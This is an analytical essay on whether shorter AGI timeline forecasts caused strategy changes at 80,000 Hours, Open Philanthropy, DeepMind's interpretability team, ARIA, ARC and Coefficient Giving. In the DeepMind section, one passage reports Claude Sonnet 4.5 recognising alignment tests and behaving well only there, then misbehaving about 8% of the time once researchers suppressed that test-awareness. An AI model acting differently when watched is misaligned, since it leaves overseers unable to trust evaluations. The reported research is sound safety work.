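In a March 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and it told readers not to expect new articles on other subjects for the foreseeable future. It would also do less to build the effective altruism community.

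80,000 Hours kept its old articles and podcast episodes online, though it might promote them less. Its job board would still list jobs outside AI, but with a higher bar. It went ahead with a book version of its career guide because the text was nearly ready and it had a publisher. Work on pandemics could still qualify, since staff would judge a project by how much it helped AI go better rather than how closely it related to AI.

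The change affected some programs much more than others. Advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI risk. Listing a global health job takes little time, but writing an article about factory farming takes time that could go to AI. The podcast changed a lot. About 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, and its team expected AI to take up about 80% of releases over the next two years.

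### The three reasons

80,000 Hours said AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also said people had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were fixed, and that it could help more of them take that chance.

80,000 Hours supported the forecast by citing Metaculus, an analysis of the limits on scaling up AI, the views of AI company insiders, and a report by someone about to join its staff. One commenter objected that an AI system could meet the Metaculus definition by passing a few tests and assembling a model car, without being able to replace an office worker. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the Metaculus question was a mediocre proxy for AGI, but had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. A colleague said the Metaculus date had moved from around 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030 three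 years later.

Bowerman also mentioned an internal strategy document behind the post, with a footnote saying that staff mainly used a DeepMind definition of AGI. A dated copy of that document would be better evidence than the announcement, because it might show which alternatives the leaders considered.

The other two reasons depend less on the date. If governments are starting to write AI laws, early advice may be unusually influential whether AGI is five or twenty years away. And 80,000 Hours can place more people in AI safety jobs when there are more such jobs. The success of ChatGPT and later models could have led to both the lawmaking and the growth in jobs, in which case AI progress would have contributed to both the new forecast and the new strategy.

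### What the forecast added

80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, so the forecast did not lead to that choice. Many of its staff also already considered AI risk their most important priority. But the ranking alone doesn't explain why 80,000 Hours narrowed its work in 2025, because it had kept covering many other problems for the previous nine years.

Several staff said their work had not changed to match their beliefs about AI timelines. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, wrote that the site did not feel consistent with the possibility of short timelines. The podcast team said the same about its choice of episodes. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours thanked people in the effective altruism community for pushing it to check whether its plans matched its beliefs about timelines. If these accounts are right, the staff's timelines shortened before the strategy changed,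 but the accounts all come from people explaining a decision they had already made.

An earlier decision fits the same pattern. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it had paused its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of promising candidates, in January 2021 because advising seemed more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because its staff thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which made programs with quicker results more attractive. It also knew more candidates by then, and there were more jobs to fill. The restart came before Bowerman took over, but 80,000 Hours wrote this explanation two years later, when short timelines were already its official reason for the larger change.

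80,000 Hours' choice of audience fits short timelines less well. Its advisers have begun to approach people who could contribute to AI safety soon, but its website still aims mostly at the younger end of an audience aged 18 to 45. A 19-year-old may need several years of training before doing anything useful about AI. 80,000 Hours might be hedging in case advanced AI arrives late, or it might be better at reaching students.

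Leadership changes help explain the timing. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, 80,000 Hours' chief executive left to run its parent organization, and the charity spent 2023 under interim leadership. 80,000 Hours wrote that this made ambitious long-term plans harder, and that it had been stable enough to develop its focus only since Bowerman's appointment in January 2024.

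Excitement about reasoning models can't have prompted 80,000 Hours to start considering its change of strategy, though it may have helped settle the decision. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, wrote in March 2025 that the organization had been discussing the change for more than a year, and OpenAI didn't release o1, the first of those models, until September 2024.

Shorter timelines therefore probably explain much of the concentration on AI but little of the choice of cause. The end of the leadership gap better explains why the change came in 2025 instead of 2023. There is little sign of a financial motive, and 80,000 Hours was not raising funds when it wrote the review.

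### What readers objected to

A commenter who worked on AI full-time thought that a central organization should not commit itself to one cause when it was so uncertain which cause was best. The commenter also pointed out that shorter timelines do not by themselves make AGI more dangerous. Koehler agreed that 80,000 Hours might lose part of its audience, but hoped that a more urgent message would attract others, including older people.

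Several readers wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a new name and keep the old brand for general advice. They thought smaller groups could not quickly replace its thirteen years of reputation and search rankings. Koehler answered that setting up a new organization would take a lot of work and time when the change felt urgent. Her main reason, however, was that a charity committed to the most pressing problems should tell people which problems it thinks are most pressing. That argument would also apply if the timeline were much longer.

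A student group organizer at the University of Chicago said the group had been sending new members to 80,000 Hours for general career advice and would probably stop. Another reader thought it more honest for 80,000 Hours to declare its view than to appear open to every cause while steering people toward AI. Staff suggested that groups offer several advice services and explain each one's priorities.

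Some readers also complained about the lack of warning. One student argued in a separate post that advance notice would have given other organizations time to fill the gaps. The objection is strong because staff had been discussing the change for over a year and could have warned people without giving them a veto. 80,000 Hours said it had published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and coordinate. Bowerman apologized for not doing more to soften the announcement, but did not change the decision.

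Another reader asked what would happen to the charity's credibility if AI progress stalled. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer. She thought a stall would probably be worse for the charity's impact but better for the world, and that she would still be glad the charity had stated its uncertain views at the time.

### The edited forecast

In a December 2025 copy of the announcement on its website, 80,000 Hours still described AGI as plausible "by 2030". By August 2026, it had changed this to "within the next decade" in both places where it gave the forecast and added a footnote. The rest of the text is almost identical, including a list of priorities for 2025. The Forum post still has the original date.

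80,000 Hours explains in the footnote that it kept the old wording through January 2026. It still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period a probability above 50%.

This leaves a wide range of possible forecasts. Staff might put 20% on the years before 2030 and 30% on the next five, for a median of about 2035, or 40% and 45%, for a median of about 2031. 80,000 Hours published no earlier figures, so outsiders can't calculate how far its forecast moved.

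The new wording is also harder to hold anyone to, because a reader in 2025 would take "within the next decade" to mean by 2035, and a reader in 2026 would take it to mean by 2036. The footnote is more helpful, because it tells readers about a change they might otherwise have missed. An organization that used the 2030 date only to create urgency would have had little reason to draw attention to a weaker forecast, though it might have wanted to avoid looking foolish in 2030.

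The edit was badly timed. In July 2026 Wiblin, who works for 80,000 Hours, said the year's events had shortened his timeline by about a year. By August, the charity had not changed its wording back.

### Why it kept the strategy

80,000 Hours expanded after lengthening its forecast. It had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024. In May 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (Koehler, 2026) reported that the organization had recently reached 50 staff and was advertising eight more positions.

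80,000 Hours might keep its strategy under a longer forecast because the strategy is the best choice under both forecasts, or because switching back would be too difficult. A skeptic could instead conclude that the forecast was never the real reason for the strategy.

Wiblin made a case for the second explanation in January 2026, when forecasts were at their longest. He pointed out that even well-known skeptics of early AGI now expected AI that could do a human worker's job in about ten years, and argued that ten years was not a comfortable amount of time to prepare. Todd made a similar argument in the 80,000 Hours primer *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, writing that the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 was "high enough to act on". Someone who reasons this way can ignore small changes in the median forecast as long as the probability stays above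 some level.

The weakness of this argument is that people could use it to excuse almost any forecast. If five and ten years both count as short, the argument's supporters should say how long a timeline would have to be before they changed their plans.

As a rough calculation, suppose that if AGI arrives within ten years, an hour of the charity's work on AI is worth R times as much as an hour on other problems. If AGI arrives later, the AI work is worth a tenth of that, because people who join the field later could do most of it. If p is the probability of AGI within ten years, AI work is the better choice when R × (p + 0.1 × (1 − p)) is greater than 1.

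The Metaculus medians can stand in for the charity's unpublished forecasts. The median time to AGI was about 35 years in March 2022, 6 years in early 2025 and 8 years in early 2026. With the exponential curve from the earlier worked example, these medians imply an 18%, 69% and 58% chance of AGI within ten years. The table shows which choice is better for different values of R.

| Value of R | 2022 forecast | Early 2025 forecast | Early 2026 forecast |
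|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Many problems | Many problems | Many problems |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Many problems | AI | Many problems |
| 1.6 to 3.8 | Many problems | AI | AI |
| Above 3.8 | AI | AI | AI |

If R is between 1.6 and 3.8, 80,000 Hours would not have changed its strategy without the forecast, and it was still right to keep the new strategy when the forecast lengthened. The fact that it didn't switch back would count against the forecast as the cause of the change only if R were between 1.4 and 1.6.

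If R is 2, the median would have to reach about 12 years (about 2038, counting from early 2026) before covering many problems became the better choice again. If R is 3, it would have to reach about 23 years (about 2049). Any loss from switching back would raise these thresholds. If rebuilding the old programs took away a quarter of their value, the threshold for R = 2 would rise from 12 years to 19.

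These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If AI work kept half its value when AGI came late, instead of a tenth, only values of R between about 1.3 and 1.7 would make the forecast necessary and the strategy still worth keeping. The exponential curve also puts more probability on the next few years than the charity's footnote suggests. The calculation ignores the fact that a charity can divide its time between problems.

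The best objection to giving the forecast a large role is that R may be above 3.8. In a strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls the dangers of advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". If its leaders already believed that in 2022, they had reason to concentrate on AI even under the old forecast, and may have been slow to act on their ranking.

The reversal test provides very little evidence here. A charity that had acted on its forecast might keep its plan after such a small change with probability 0.95, and one that had used the forecast as a justification might do so with probability 0.98. A reader who initially put the chance that the forecast was a cause at 50% would lower it to 49% after seeing the plan kept. The longer forecasts also lasted only a few months.

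### The missing condition for going back

80,000 Hours said in its announcement that it would revisit its priorities after 2025 but had "a reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach.

In its main statements since then, 80,000 Hours has not given the kind of checkable condition for returning to its old focus that a reader had requested. Its 2025 review covered only past events and deliberately left out future plans. In the May 2026 statement, 80,000 Hours says it would change its strategy if it came to see another global problem as more pressing than advanced AI. This condition depends on how it ranks problems, and it ranked AI first even when most of its staff expected AGI much later, so a longer forecast might never trigger a change.

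The same statement gives five reasons for the focus on AI, and only one includes a date. 80,000 Hours writes that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will "likely" exist by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. In a footnote, it says that it chose a conservative date to keep the page from becoming outdated, and that readers should not treat that date as its current timeline. Even so, 80,000 Hours was willing to defend the strategy with a median that could be almost 14 years away. In the calculation above, that makes sense only if R is at least about 2.2, or if switching back is hard.

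80,000 Hours could use this reasoning to set a condition that outsiders can check. If R were 3, for example, it could promise to reconsider its focus when its staff put the chance of AGI within ten years below about 25%. For the promise to be useful, 80,000 Hours would also have to publish its forecast regularly, based on the DeepMind definition of AGI that its staff use.

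## Comparing organizations that saw the same evidence

Comparing MIRI with other organizations that saw the same AI systems appear is a rough substitute for knowing what it would have done in 2023 with a different forecast. If two groups with similar forecasts choose different strategies, something other than the forecast explains the difference. When groups choose the same strategy despite very different forecasts, at least one of them has reasons that don't depend on a short timeline.

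These comparisons show only that the forecast can't be the whole explanation. It may still have mattered, just as a recession may lead one shop to cut prices and another to cut staff when neither would have done anything in a good year.

The comparison also has few cases, and they are not independent. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI in 2013, was reviewing forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy by 2016, and now works at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Open Philanthropy supplied most of MIRI's income in 2020. When groups this close agree about timelines, one may have persuaded the other. Their published forecasts may also differ from what they say in private, as at least one case below suggests.

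### Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained in 2016 why it was about to make AI risk a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. The term means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was only fairly confident of the 10% figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%.

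He gave little weight to surveys because he thought most experts had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three researchers who were also close friends. Amodei and Olah later cofounded Anthropic.

Karnofsky also said what Open Philanthropy would do under a different forecast, which most organizations leave outsiders to work out. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, Open Philanthropy would still work on the problem but would give it lower priority. By his account, the forecast determined the scale of the commitment, not the choice of cause. This is better evidence than most such statements because he wrote it before the work had succeeded or failed.

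He used to think that technical work done now would be irrelevant by the time transformative AI arrived. The possibility that it would arrive within 20 years weakened that objection, and so did conversations that convinced him there was useful work to do however long it took. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he connected his new view of AI risk with a higher opinion of the effective altruism community, through which he had met his technical advisers. Getting to know these people may have changed both his forecast and his priorities.

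Less than a year later, MIRI cited a higher chance of AGI before 2035, almost the same date Open Philanthropy had used. MIRI turned to private research, while Open Philanthropy set out to interest leading machine learning researchers in the problem and to support the field for many years. Karnofsky thought philanthropy was particularly good at such slow investments. The organizations' strategies probably differed more because of what each was good at and how much each expected from mainstream researchers than because of their forecast dates. But if MIRI's leaders privately thought the chance was 50%, the two forecasts were very different.

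### Did a long forecast control the money?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast with a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods, assumed that better algorithms would gradually reduce that amount, and projected when someone could afford the training. Her computation estimates ranged from about 10^28 operations, if training resembled one human lifetime of learning, to 10^41, if it resembled all of animal evolution. She shortened her forecast considerably two years later.

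Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, alleged that forecasts like this one and estimates that the risk of catastrophe was below 10% had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He recalled its staff telling him in person that such views would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT. He said he would not change his mind if shown only that staff had been free to disagree in meetings or that the organization had conceded a 10% chance of early arrival.

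One commenter agreed that Open Philanthropy's median timeline around 2020 was roughly 30 years, but thought this had little effect on its grants for technical research. The commenter wrote that funders nearly always aim at early, dangerous scenarios because those are easier to influence. Cotton-Barratt makes the same argument for giving early arrival extra weight. Another commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 post and estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years. This commenter thought a funder that simply assumed a date more than 30 years away would have made very different grants.

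These replies show that Yudkowsky was wrong to treat the median as the forecast that mattered, but a shorter median could still have changed what a funder did. On the exponential curve used earlier, shortening the median from 30 years to 15 raises the chance of arrival within ten years from 21% to 37%. That would have given a funder already aiming at early scenarios reason to spend more on them, or to spend sooner.

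MIRI's funding also doesn't fit the charge well. Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI, a group with short timelines, grew almost ninefold between 2016 and 2020, when Open Philanthropy's median timeline was supposedly too long. The small grant in 2016 may have had more to do with reputation than timelines. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard that academics told Open Philanthropy staff that MIRI was a bad organization to be associated with.

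Yudkowsky answered that the kind of money mattered as well as the amount. He argued that when funders tell researchers that AI is probably far off, they get papers that do more harm than good. A former grantee remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member refusing to give an opinion when asked, so that grantees would not adapt their views to match. Researchers could still have guessed what their funder believed from reports like Cotra's.

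Another commenter described a confidential 2018 talk hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was worth getting into without convincing them that it was dangerous. The account is anonymous, comes seven years after the event, and concerns advisers rather than the people who approved grants. If it is accurate, people close to Open Philanthropy took early arrival more seriously than its publications suggested, which weakens the claim that long timelines prevailed. But it also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about what the organization promoted in public, because such secrecy would have made that problem worse.

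Cotra and Kokotajlo had the same model and the same published data, but their medians were twenty years apart. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his forecasting as building on Cotra's, although he reached about 2030 by assuming that training would need much less computation. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose a date by intuition and then look for inputs that produce it. A more charitable reading is that the method showed which input they disagreed about.

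### DeepMind's interpretability team

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In late 2025, the team announced that over the previous year it had given up that goal in favor of solving specific safety problems and testing its methods on current models.

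The section "Why pivot now?" in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't mention timelines. The team says there that it pivoted because AI models had become capable enough to show the behavior it wanted to study, ambitious interpretability had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques struggled with that behavior.

Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, a tool that tries to separate a network's internal activity into concepts people can recognize. The team spent most of 2024 on them and made their reconstructions of the activity more accurate, but could not say what level of accuracy would be useful. It then tried them on practical tasks, predicting, for example, that a classifier built on these concepts would handle unfamiliar data better. This turned out to be mostly false. The tool was good at suggesting things nobody had thought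 to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

A success at Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it recognized them as tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on two prompts, one about being tested and one about real use, and subtracted the difference from the model's activity. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers did this without understanding most of what was going on inside the model.

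Timelines appear later in the announcement, where the Google DeepMind team lists the beliefs its new approach depends on. The team wants its work to produce results within about ten years, and considers AGI in two to five years likely enough to favor work that would be useful by then. But it also argues that quick feedback speeds up research even if AGI is 20 years away, and that either point is enough to justify some of the new approach. In terms of the five roles described earlier, the team is claiming overdetermination, which organizations seldom do so openly.

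Statements from before and after the announcement suggest that the forecast played a small part. In September 2025, two months before the announcement, Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, by reporting Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The reasons were technical and practical. In a December talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discussed the weak results and the better models but did not argue from timelines, though that would have been an easy way to impress the urgency of the work on an audience of safety researchers.

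Some readers thought the ten-year limit mattered more than that. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people who demand a payoff within ten years will avoid the open-ended curiosity that leads to major discoveries, and asked how Newton could have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. If that is right, a moderately short planning horizon can rule out some kinds of research even when nobody cites a forecast. This would be an example of what Weiss called conceptual use.

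### A cancellation without a disappointment

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, changed its Safeguarded AI program in the same month. The program builds mathematical tools for proving that AI systems and other software behave safely. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop specialized AI that could use those tools, but canceled that phase shortly before applications closed.

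In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. He told two colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants, and one of them asked why they didn't stop at once.

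ARIA is the clearest case here of a forecast causing a change in strategy. Dalrymple said the new expectation made one part of the plan nearly worthless, and ARIA canceled that part while expanding the tools. He reported no failed research and still believed in the program's original vision. Poor applications are an unlikely explanation, because the application deadline had not passed. He also moved the tools' first uses from physical control systems toward software such as firewalls, as one would expect with a shorter timeline, partly because ARIA needed results sooner and software gives quicker feedback.

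Dalrymple shortened his timelines during 2025, while the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved more than two years further away. An outsider relying on Metaculus would have wrongly concluded that ARIA had less reason to hurry. Dalrymple, however, was forecasting not AGI but particular skills in mathematics and programming, which improved quickly that year.

### A theoretical program that continued

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that does theoretical research, wants to explain a neural network's behavior so completely that one could calculate how the network will act in new situations without running it. Computers would find these explanations, which would be mathematical objects probably too large for people to read. This goal is at least as ambitious as the one DeepMind's team gave up.

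Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and kept this program. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gave no date for superhuman AI but wrote as if it could arrive while the research was still going on. He put ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. He thought even a successful effort to delay dangerous AI would probably gain "months or years rather than decades".

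MIRI argued for leaving research, but Christiano used similar premises to argue for starting work early on a new alignment approach. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects the people in charge to be too busy with emergencies to develop a new approach from scratch, so somebody should have one ready. In the reverse of MIRI's move, he reduced his work advising governments and AI developers to make time for this research.

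The program is not as slow as it sounds, for two reasons. ARC expects AI to do more and more of its technical work and is hiring someone to speed this up, so faster AI progress gives it better tools as well as less time. Christiano also thinks that if the idea is wrong, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months, an early warning that MIRI's agent foundations work didn't offer.

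The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and DeepMind's team were working on closely related problems, and both took early AGI seriously, but they judged their own progress differently. A researcher wrote on ARC's website that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. In a reply to criticism of ARC's plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that most of the answers were much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier.

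These are insiders' opinions. ARC's leaders were encouraged enough to continue, but ARC has yet to produce the results it is aiming for. Christiano acknowledged that ARC cannot fully explain even the simplest networks. *Have we already lost*, a pessimistic review of the field, counts ARC's agenda among several ambitious ones that have not "paid off in a massive way".

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organization called Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed (2026), which summarizes an interview from June. He wants to slow AI development now while pursuing a much wider range of theoretical and practical alignment research. Unlike MIRI's leaders, he has not lost faith in research, even though his timeline is shorter than the median at MIRI in 2023.

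### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Coefficient Giving, Resolution's largest known backer, approved $160 million for it. The grant is part of the clearest case in 2026 of an organization citing timelines as a reason to change strategy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to AI safety and security rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026.

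The head of this work gave two reasons. The first was that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. The head's own timeline had shortened because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the technology. The second was that a wave of new donations might be coming, and organizations would need time to grow before they could spend the money well. The head added that most of the work would be worth doing even under long timelines.

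Comparing Coefficient Giving's spending across causes helps separate the effect of shorter timelines from that of a larger budget. Between 2024 and 2025, its biosecurity spending rose from $30 million to $65 million, slightly faster than its AI spending. It was also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare. Faster AI progress may make pandemics more dangerous, but it is a weak reason to spend more on farm animal welfare. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects the growth in global health grants to wealth from AI companies, whose share prices depend on the same progress that shortened the forecasts. AI progress therefore probably contributed to both the larger budget and the shorter timeline.

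The forecast explains other parts of the change better. In 2025 the organization set up a team to plan specifically for transformative AI within a few years. It also simplified its approval process, so that a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator, and it approved $10 million for an institute 12 days after the first conversation. A rich funder with a long timeline would have had less reason to hurry. But the program had also been under a new head for 18 months, and new managers often speed things up.

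### What recurs across the cases

| Organization | Forecast | Other stated reasons | Action | Earlier or later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | At least 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Few other funders; useful work to do now | Made AI risk a major priority | Increased grants to MIRI; published a 2050 median in 2020 |
| DeepMind interpretability team, 2025 | AGI possible in 2–5 years | Disappointing results; better models to study | Gave up near-complete reverse-engineering | Had already cut back sparse autoencoder work |
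| ARIA, 2025 | Needed AI skills arriving sooner than planned | Growing risk of cyberattacks | Canceled a funding phase; broadened its tools | Kept the program's overall aim |
| ARC, 2026 | No date; little time even with a delay | Existing methods may stop working | Kept its theoretical program | Began hiring to expand and automate it |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Transformative AI possible within a few years | Possible wave of new donations | Roughly tripled AI safety commitments in a year | Had set up a short-timelines team; expanded unrelated giving too |

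Organizations that cited short timelines when abandoning research had usually also found that research disappointing. This was true of MIRI when it dropped its main program in 2020 and its agent foundations team in 2024, and of DeepMind's team when it changed course. ARIA is the exception, but it canceled a phase that had not yet begun. ARC felt a similar urgency but continued its research, which it thought was going well.

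Organizations that expanded their work on AI had no failure to report. Open Philanthropy (in 2016), OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving (in 2026) each cited a forecast together with a new opportunity, such as a neglected field or more jobs to fill. A short timeline seems to make leaders act on what they already believe about their options, so they drop a project sooner if they have lost confidence in it and spend more where they see an opportunity.

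Few of these organizations claimed to base their strategy entirely on the forecast. Karnofsky, DeepMind's team and Coefficient Giving each said that much of their work would also make sense with a longer timeline. Critics who accuse such groups of using a forecast as an excuse, and admirers who praise them for following one, often overstate what the groups claimed.

### Announced changes are a biased sample

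One reader thanked Nanda for explaining his team's decision and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Organizations that don't change have even less reason to publish an explanation. ARC's reasons for continuing are public largely because a new director wanted to recruit staff.

Looking only at announcements that cite timelines can be misleading. Suppose 20 groups shorten their timelines and 20 others do not, and four in each set change strategy for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts. Shorter timelines have made no difference, since a fifth of each set changed strategy. But if the four groups that did both mention their timelines in their announcements, a reader who collects only such announcements will find those four and miss the 16 that shortened their timelines and carried on as before.

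The same problem affects the link between abandoned programs and disappointing results. Groups that continue despite poor results rarely say so publicly, so poor results may lead to a change of strategy much less often than these cases suggest.

A researcher could get better evidence by choosing organizations without regard to what they later did, such as every group that received an AI safety grant in 2022, and asking each one every year for its forecast and main projects. Funders already collect much of this information in applications and progress reports, and could publish it in anonymous form. Until that data is available, renewed grants, job advertisements and annual plans are the best places to look for groups that saw the same evidence and kept their strategy.
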